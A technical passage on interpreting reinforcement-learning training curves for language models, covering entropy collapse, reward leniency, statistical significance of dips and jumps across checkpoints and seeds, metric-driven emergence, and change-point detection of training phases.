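A policy stops exploring when it puts so much probability on a few responses that it rarely samples others. Researchers usually track this with token entropy. In a search agent that Verma trained, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring.

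Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula related entropy H to held-out accuracy R:

R = −a e^H + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. As entropy falls to zero, accuracy approaches b − a. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 33.6% at an entropy of 0.6, 47.9% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. Once entropy has fallen to 0.1, accuracy can rise only about two more percentage points.

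In their runs, entropy fell about as quickly as accuracy rose. By step 200, entropy had completed 73% of its fall. By step 800, it had completed 94%, and accuracy had made 93% of its gain. These researchers had removed prompts whose responses all received the same reward, so such prompts did not directly cause the plateau, though removing them may have left fewer prompts for training.

Entropy usually falls because training raises the probability of successful answers that are already common. If a rare answer succeeds, reinforcing it can raise entropy. In the two-response case, entropy is 0.056 at a success rate of 1%, reaches its maximum of 0.693 at 50%, and then falls. A policy that rarely succeeds at the start should therefore gain both reward and entropy at first. The law of Cui and colleagues fits models that already have a fair chance of success better than it fits these slow starts.

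Low entropy and equal rewards can reinforce each other. A policy with very low entropy gives nearly identical answers to a prompt, so more of its groups have equal rewards and provide no learning signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models given different amounts of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. Models with more fine-tuning had lower entropy. At GRPO step 10, the model fine-tuned for one pass through the examples had 4.3 times the entropy of the model fine-tuned for 5.8 passes, and GRPO increased this ratio to 12.3 by step 400.

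But low entropy does not always mean that a policy has lost useful alternatives. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) separate the average token entropy into parts from successful and failed answers:

H = p₊H₊ + p₋H₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of successes and failures. Failed answers had higher entropy at the end of all 12 training runs. Suppose successes have an entropy of 0.2 and failures 0.5. If the success rate rises from 40% to 80%, the average falls from 0.38 to 0.26, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied.

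Yu and colleagues trained Qwen models of two sizes with six versions of the training objective. The runs ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the two models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. Each run used only one seed, so small differences between methods mean little. Still, these results make it hard to treat entropy as a general measure of how much a model can still improve.

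In another of their runs, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with a method called Clip-Cov had a much larger loss, falling from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, and did not recover. Its answers ran up to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The model's behaviour really did change, but the score doesn't measure how much mathematical ability remained, because nearly every answer lacked a properly marked final answer. Once almost all rollouts failed, the model had no differences in reward to learn from in most updates.

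Raising entropy has not reliably removed plateaus either. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), a model that started GRPO with higher entropy had no detectable advantage at the end, when all three versions solved between 72% and 74% of geometry problems within 16 attempts. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that training later stalled even with a method that prevented entropy collapse. A lack of exploration is therefore one possible cause of a plateau, but low entropy alone does not establish that it is the cause.

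Ghosh and colleagues suggest checking when entropy falls. A fall after reward has plateaued matters less than an earlier one, which may mean that the policy has narrowed too soon. A more direct check is to sample many answers from a plateau checkpoint. If some are correct, training still has correct answers to reinforce and may be stalling for another reason.

Entropy may not fall steadily in agents that act over several turns. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents to do simulated household tasks and shop on a simulated website. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required format. It then rose sharply and subsided, often several times, and the reward often stalled or fell during the rises.

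Li and colleagues attribute the cycles to similarities between successful and failed attempts. When training makes a failed attempt less likely, it can also make similar successful attempts less likely. The policy then becomes more varied, which makes the attempts easier to distinguish and lets training favour the successful ones again. As the policy settles on these, its attempts become more alike and the cycle can restart. During the rises, agents repeated sentences more often and chose product features that did not exist.

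Their remedy pushes the model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts apart. With it, a Llama model whose success rate had collapsed to 0% under GRPO reached 79.7%, which supports their explanation. Negotiating agents also act over several turns, and a failed negotiation can closely resemble a successful one until the last offer, so similar cycles could occur when training them. These cycles would be a different process from the oscillator's swings around a fixed reward level.

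### Strict and lenient rewards

A more lenient reward can shorten a slow start, but it can also slow the final improvement. Patel and colleagues studied this by rewarding their learner whenever at least n of its T decisions were right.

With 10 decisions and a learner that guesses, a reward for a perfect sequence comes once in 1,024 attempts. A reward for at least eight right decisions comes 56 times as often, but early learning is only 36 times as fast because the reward also reinforces the mistakes in some of these attempts. In general, rewarding at least n right decisions out of T, instead of only a perfect sequence, speeds up early learning by a factor of the binomial coefficient C(T − 1, n − 1), here C(9, 7) = 36.

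Late in training, the lenient reward becomes a disadvantage. An almost perfect learner still earns the full reward when it makes one or two mistakes, so it has less reason to eliminate them. With a constant learning rate and no limit on the size of the learner's parameters, the error after a long training time t shrinks approximately as

√(log t / t) for the strict reward,

(log t)^(−1/(T − n)) for a lenient one.

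If t grows from 100 to 10,000, the error falls by a factor of about 7 under the strict reward. It only halves if the learner may make one mistake, and falls by about 29% if it may make two. Under a more lenient reward, the curve can therefore rise much earlier and then appear to plateau, even though the learner could still improve under a stricter one.

The learner is far simpler than a language model, and its decisions are independent. Still, the result fits the Manufactoria runs, where partial credit got training started but only the strict reward led to complete solutions.

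## Statistical tests for dips, jumps and phase boundaries

Each point on the hotel agent's curve is an average over 20 dialogues, so chance must account for some of the rises and falls. Zhuang and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied from one dialogue to the next. If their standard deviation was 10 points, the standard error of one checkpoint's average was 10/√20 = 2.2 points. (Dropping the highest and lowest scores would change this only a little.)

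For two checkpoints tested on different dialogues, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.2 = 3.2 points, so the difference must exceed about 1.96 × 3.2 = 6.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. The 14-point rise is well above this threshold, but a late dip of three or four points is below it.

The 6-point threshold applies only to two checkpoints that the researcher picked before seeing the results. Someone who scans a curve for its deepest dip is comparing many pairs, and 20 checkpoints make 190 pairs. Even if all 20 were equally good, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 8 points on average. Tukey's range test, a standard correction for this, raises the threshold to about 11 points, which the 14-point rise still exceeds.

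Testing every checkpoint on the same dialogues makes the comparison sharper, because a difficult hotel manager then lowers all the scores together. If ρ is the correlation between two checkpoints' scores on the same dialogue, the standard error of the difference is

σ √(2(1 − ρ)/n).

With σ = 10, n = 20 and ρ = 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and the threshold for a single planned comparison drops from 6.2 to 3.4 points. To get the same precision from separate sets of dialogues, Fliggy would need about 67 per checkpoint. However, a fixed set misses the same situations at every checkpoint. If none of the 20 managers is angry, the test won't detect that a checkpoint has lost the ability to calm people down.

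For a deal rate p over n independent negotiations, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.0 points for a rate of 70% over 512 negotiations. But the buyer negotiated eight times over each product, and some products are easier than others, so the outcomes are not independent. If the outcomes of two negotiations over the same product have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times as large, and the standard error is 3.6 points. A dip of ten points or more that lasted several steps would still be hard to explain by chance.

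### Picking the best checkpoint

Researchers often report the checkpoint with the highest score, which favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. The highest score among 20 equally good checkpoints is on average 1.87 standard errors above their true level. With a standard error of 2.2 points, that is about 4 points of luck, most of which disappears on a retest.

For example, on the 36-question test that Verma later enlarged, a search agent's step-750 checkpoint scored 66.7% on one set of trivia questions and 41.7% on another. With 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The 95% margin of error with 36 questions is about ±16 points, so chance could easily explain both drops.

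*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares ways to branch a model's solutions during training. Across 24 runs, it finds that scores at the best checkpoints were 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than scores after a fixed amount of training. Some of this gap may be real, since a run can peak and then decline, but it was large enough to change a ranking. Two of the paper's own methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% in mathematics at their best checkpoints, and both scored 21.2% at the fixed point.

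One simple remedy is to choose the checkpoint on some of the questions and report its score on the others, as *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) does with a 30/70 split. Another is to compare every run at the same training step. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) did this in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, where they trained language models to play the dungeon game NetHack and compared them all after 264 updates.

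The bias is less of a problem in a safety test, because the highest score among several checkpoints tends to overstate what any one of them can do, and overstating capability is the safer error.

### Noise in the test and noise between runs

A checkpoint's score also depends on the training seed. If σ_run is the spread between training runs and σ_test the standard error of the test, a score from a single run varies by

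√(σ_run² + σ_test²).

With σ_run = 1 and σ_test = 2.2, the total is 2.4 points. A test with twenty times as many questions cuts σ_test to 0.5, but the total only falls to 1.1. The same formula can be used to estimate σ_run. If repeated runs differ by 2.5 points and the test accounts for 2.2, the runs themselves differ by about √(2.5² − 2.2²) = 1.2 points.

Researchers learned how much random seeds matter well before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to run, repeating the training ten times with identical settings but different seeds. They averaged the runs in two groups of five and got significantly different learning curves (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Since only the seeds differed, this was a false positive. The p-value is probably too small, because the test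 covered the whole of training and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. Still, five runs were plainly too few, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that none of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing averages from five runs per game on a set of Atari games gives a false positive more than half the time. This is roughly the rate to expect when comparing averages without intervals, because two identical methods almost never tie and the new one comes out ahead about half the time. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of the runs. This makes sense for ranking methods, but it can hide dips, because if only one of four runs collapses, that run is left out.

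Recent studies of language models mostly find smaller differences between runs, though they vary a good deal:

- *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to find buttons and menus on a screen, tested one checkpoint three times and got exactly 278 of 510 right each time, because the model always chose its most likely answer. Three training seeds still differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) repeated its reinforcement-learning pipeline and found a standard deviation of 0.8 points on its core benchmarks and 1.0 on others. Individual benchmarks varied more, mostly because of noise in the test.
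- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds. Scores varied by half a point or less with 32 billion parameters and by 0.7 to 1.0 points with 7 billion.
- *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) retested fixed checkpoints. Scores varied by 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 problems and by 0.2 to 0.8 on 83, while three training runs varied by 0.3.
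- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the spread between fine-tuning runs to be about twice the usual sampling error.

Verma's runs varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods 80% of the time, Verma calculates that each needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

runs. With σ = 5 points, that means 16 runs each for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. With σ = 1, four runs each would be enough for 2 points. Researchers therefore have to measure σ on their own set-up before they can say how many seeds they need.

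Almost all of these figures describe models late in training, when curves are fairly flat. Runs probably differ more where the curve is steep. If the score is rising by 2 points per step and the rise starts three steps later in one run than in another, the two runs are 6 points apart for a while even if they end at the same score.

A statistical test can include thousands of answers from only a few runs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) pooled 21,342 answers from two seeds, with improvements of 1.0 and 0.7 points, and found a gain with p = 0.00027. This is strong evidence of a gain for these checkpoints, but the paper describes its two seeds as indicators of variance, not a distribution.

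Pairing runs by seed can help, much as reusing the same dialogues does. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO on three seeds and found an average gain of 0.89 points (p = 0.027). For three pairs, this p-value implies that the gain varied by only about a quarter of a point between seeds. The seeds agreed less at pass@1 in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), where a modified version of GRPO beat the original on only one seed of three. At pass@256 it won on all three, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. With a single seed, the pass@1 comparison could have been wrong in either direction.

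The same caution applies to whether a phase occurs at all. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* first found that one method escaped a low-scoring plateau on all three seeds tested, but with eight seeds it escaped on only six. If the true escape rate is 75%, all three seeds in a three-seed test would escape 42% of the time. At 95% confidence, three escapes out of three rule out only rates below about 37%, while ten out of ten would rule out rates below about 74%.

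Averaging several runs into one curve can also hide a dip. Suppose three runs each lose 15 points for eight steps, one immediately after another. Their average shows a shallow dip of 5 points lasting 24 steps. Plotting each run separately avoids this.

### Jumps that come from the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described sudden gains between smaller and larger models as emergent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Theirs is the best-known argument that researchers mistake a feature of the score for a change in the model.

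If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. A step accuracy of 0.8 gives a success rate of 11%, 0.9 gives 35% and 0.99 gives 90%. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only 2 percentage points, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. A plot of completed tasks can therefore show a long flat stretch and then a sharp rise while the share of correct steps improves steadily.

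Addition works similarly, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, larger models got progressively more of the digits right, as Quanta Magazine explained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, shows how a pass mark can also turn a smoothly rising score into a sudden jump, because the test only records whether the score has crossed a threshold.

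The choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps, but later work has found others that it can't explain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a study in which some abilities appeared, even on continuous metrics, once a model's pretraining loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly even when measured by validation loss, which has no pass/fail threshold. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also concludes that metrics account for only some jumps, and that nobody yet knows in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

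Some newer evidence comes from single training runs, so it is more relevant to checkpoint curves than comparisons between model sizes are. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some abilities appeared sharply and at unpredictable times, when the model learned which earlier words the task required it to attend to. These were pretraining runs, so reinforcement learning may behave differently.

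Whether a curve looks smooth or sudden can also depend on how many seeds are trained. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained on addition tended to end up either good or bad at longer sums, depending on the seed. Suppose three runs in ten score 90% and the others 10%. The average is 34%, a score that no run had. If six in ten succeed at the next model size, the average rises to 58%, which looks like gradual improvement even though each run either has the ability or lacks it. A researcher who trains only one seed per size might instead get a bad run at one size and a good one at the next, and report a breakthrough.

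Averaging over data can also hide jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) divided a model's overall loss curve into parts and found many abrupt changes that weren't visible in the smooth total. The shape of a curve alone doesn't prove that learning was gradual or that a jump came from a new mechanism.

### Why a metric cannot create a dip

The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues can explain jumps but not dips. Suppose an underlying quantity q never falls during training, and the expected score is f(q), where f is any increasing function. Then f can make a small gain in q look like a jump or a large gain look like a plateau, but if q is at least as high at step 40 as at step 20, the expected score is too.

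All-or-nothing scoring can make a small drop in skill look large. If step accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.97, success on a ten-step task falls from 90% to 74%. The dip is real, but much bigger on the plot than in the underlying skill. Giving partial credit would show its true size.

The rule requires a single underlying quantity, and an average often isn't one. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of ten-step task. An early checkpoint gets every step right on the first kind and 70% on the second, so its average step accuracy is 85%. A later checkpoint gets 90% right on both. Average step accuracy has risen by 5 points, but the share of completed tasks has fallen from 51% to 35%. Both results are correct, because the later checkpoint is worse at the first kind of task and better at the second, and the two metrics weight these changes differently.

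When a curve dips, some part of the behaviour got worse by the test's standard, the test changed, or the score fell by chance. All-or-nothing scoring alone cannot explain the dip.

### When the questions change

Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems sorted from easy to hard by how often the model had solved them in eight attempts before training. They started with problems it had solved three to six times, then used those it had solved twice, and then those it had solved once, mixing some unsolved problems into each stage. They then repeated the whole sequence.

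The average reward peaked at 0.72 in the easy stage, 0.45 in the middle stage and 0.40 in the hard stage, dropping each time harder problems were introduced. When the easy problems returned, the reward started at 0.74, compared with 0.50 the first time, so the model had kept its skill on them. The reward had been 0.26 at the end of the hard stage, and a rise that large in one step must come from the change in problems rather than from learning. A plot without the stage boundaries would make the falling peaks look like a continuing loss of skill.

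Sudalairaj and colleagues also retested the model on the full set of problems after the first pass. The share it never solved in eight attempts had fallen from 37.6% to 29.6%, and the share it solved nearly every time had risen from 9.1% to 34.4%. These were training problems, so some of the gain may be memorization. Even so, the model had clearly improved on the full set while its reward curve went down.

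Within the hard stage, the reward rose from 0.27 to 0.40 and then fell to 0.26, even though the problems had all been about equally hard at the start. The batches may have differed by chance, or the model may have got worse at these problems. Testing it on a fixed set of hard problems every few steps would have shown which.

This can happen even when nobody sorts the problems on purpose. A model that solves 80% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones scores 75% on a batch that is nine-tenths easy. If it later solves 85% and 35%, but the batch is half hard, it scores 60%, a drop of 15 points despite improving on both kinds of problem. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) attributes large swings in its reward curve to batches that mixed different families of tasks. Plotting each kind of problem separately, or weighting them the same way at every step, removes the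 effect.

Less visible changes to a test can matter just as much. Verma tested the same search agent twice, each time on 500 questions per dataset, and got an overall score of 30.8% in one evaluation and about 23.1% in the other. With so many questions, sampling error can hardly explain a gap of nearly 8 points. Something in the procedure must have differed, but Verma had not identified what. If the two evaluations had come from successive checkpoints, the gap would have looked like a serious loss of ability.

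### Finding boundaries by calculation

Researchers usually draw phase boundaries where a curve seems to bend. A change-point method replaces this judgement with a rule. In its simplest form, it divides the curve into segments, gives each segment its own average, and looks for the division with the lowest

total squared error + β × number of boundaries.

Without the penalty β, the method would put a boundary between almost every pair of checkpoints, because each extra boundary lets the averages follow the scores more closely.

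Here are twelve invented deal rates, in percent, from checkpoints at equal intervals: 68, 73, 70, 73, 53, 47, 52, 48, 87, 92, 93, 88. Each has a standard error of about 3 points. A common penalty is β = 2σ² log n, which is about 45 for σ = 3 and n = 12.

| Boundaries | Best position | Squared error | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3,273 | 3,273 |
| 1 | after the 8th | 952 | 997 |
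| 2 | after the 4th and 8th | 70 | 160 |
| 3 | after the 4th and 8th, plus one more | 58 | 193 |

The lowest total is 160, so the method finds two boundaries separating three phases, with average deal rates of 71%, 50% and 90%. A third boundary would reduce the error by only 12, less than the penalty of 45. With a penalty of 10, however, the method finds six boundaries in the same twelve numbers.

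Results on real data can be just as sensitive to the penalty. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) looked for shifts in how groups of agents talked over time. The number of boundaries it found in one series fell from 22 to 12 to 5 as the penalty rose through the tested range. A claim that training has three phases should therefore come with the range of penalties that give three.

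The method also assumes that the score is flat within each phase, which describes most learning curves badly. If twelve scores climb in a straight line from 40 to 84 in steps of 4, the method with a penalty of 45 finds three boundaries and divides steady progress into four spurious phases. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* subtracted a straight-line trend before looking for boundaries, which avoids this mistake.

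Segmented regression is another solution. It fits straight lines that meet at the boundaries, for example

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ),

where the slope is b before step τ and b + c after it. On the straight climb, c would be zero and there would be no boundary. But a smooth S-curve is not made of straight lines either, and with enough data this method will divide it into a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau. A fair test compares the segments with a single smooth curve, penalises both for the number of constants they use, and checks which one better predicts checkpoints left out of the fit.

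Searching for the best τ also makes a good fit by chance more likely, so ordinary p-values are too small. To correct for this, the researcher simulates a thousand curves with the same noise but no boundary and searches each one in the same way. The corrected p-value is the fraction of these curves that produce a boundary fitting at least as well as the one found in the real data.

Smoothing the scores before the search is a mistake because it can make one unlucky test look like a phase. Suppose 16 checkpoints all have a true score of 70, and 15 of them score exactly 70 while one scores 62 by chance. With a standard error of 3 points, the method finds no boundary, because isolating the low score would reduce the squared error by 60 but add about 100 in penalties. A moving average over five checkpoints lowers five consecutive scores to 68.4 and reduces the typical difference between neighbours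 to a fifth of its former size. If the researcher estimates the noise from those smaller differences, the penalty becomes so small that the method finds two boundaries, one at each end of the five lowered scores.

A hidden Markov model can combine several measures and several runs. In the model, each checkpoint is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values for measures such as deal rate, opening offer and conversation length. The model also estimates the chance of moving from one state to another between checkpoints. If the chance of staying in a state is 0.9, an average visit lasts ten checkpoints. All runs share the same states but can enter them at different times, so a deadlock that starts at step 12 in one run and step 18 in another can count as the same phase.

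This suits negotiation well, but it needs many runs. Researchers usually choose the number of states by fitting the model to most of the runs and checking how well it predicts the rest, which is impossible with only one run. The model will also assign every checkpoint to a state even if the policy is changing continuously, so a neat sequence of states is evidence of phases only if the model predicts new runs better than a smooth curve does.

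Several studies have applied change-point methods to pretraining checkpoints. *The Ignition Index* (2026) used the PELT method on 19 checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter model and found a boundary at step 256, where the average of its measure of internal activity rose from 39.6 to 66.0. The previous checkpoint was at step 128, so the change could have happened anywhere between the two. The measure also rose and fell during training, and the averages before and after the boundary don't show those fluctuations.

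Papers differ in what they conclude from a detected boundary. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) looks for shifts in how strongly a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and interprets each shift as a qualitative transition in what the model can distinguish. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* is more careful, treating each boundary as only a candidate until a different kind of measurement changes at the same point.

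### Checks for a claimed phase

A researcher who thinks that a training run has a distinct phase can test the claim in the following order. Only the steps that use new seeds or interventions require more training, and the rest can be done with saved checkpoints.

1. Test all the checkpoints again on the same items, with the same prompt, length limit, sampling settings and opponent. If the dip disappears, the original test caused it. If the items vary in difficulty, plot the easy and hard ones separately.

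2. Put an interval around each difference between checkpoints, using paired scores where possible, and allow for having searched the curve for its most striking feature. The boundary needs an interval too. Resampling the test items and repeating the search many times might show, for example, that a boundary at step 30 could equally well be anywhere between 20 and 45.

3. Repeat the training with several seeds and look at each run separately. The phase should appear in most of them, in the same order, though not necessarily at the same step. The researcher should write down what counts as the phase before looking, because almost any curve has a stretch that resembles a plateau.

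4. Look for the same change in a second measure that doesn't depend on the first. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a tiny model on Shakespeare and found that several word statistics shifted together as its output changed from fragments to real words, while the ordinary loss curve showed nothing unusual. The two measures need not move at exactly the same step. In Verma's runs, the training score trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so a strict rule about timing would reject some real changes.

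5. Bring in an opponent, listener or judge that had no part in training and, for persuasion, test a few checkpoints on people. A dip that then disappears depended on the original opponent, listener or judge.

6. Change something in training that should move the boundary, and predict by how much. If harder problems cause a drop in reward, introducing them 50 steps later should delay the drop by about 50 steps. If a buyer's deals dry up because its opening offers are too low, training that keeps the offers moderate should prevent the dip. A boundary that stays where it was counts against the proposed cause, even if the phase itself is real.
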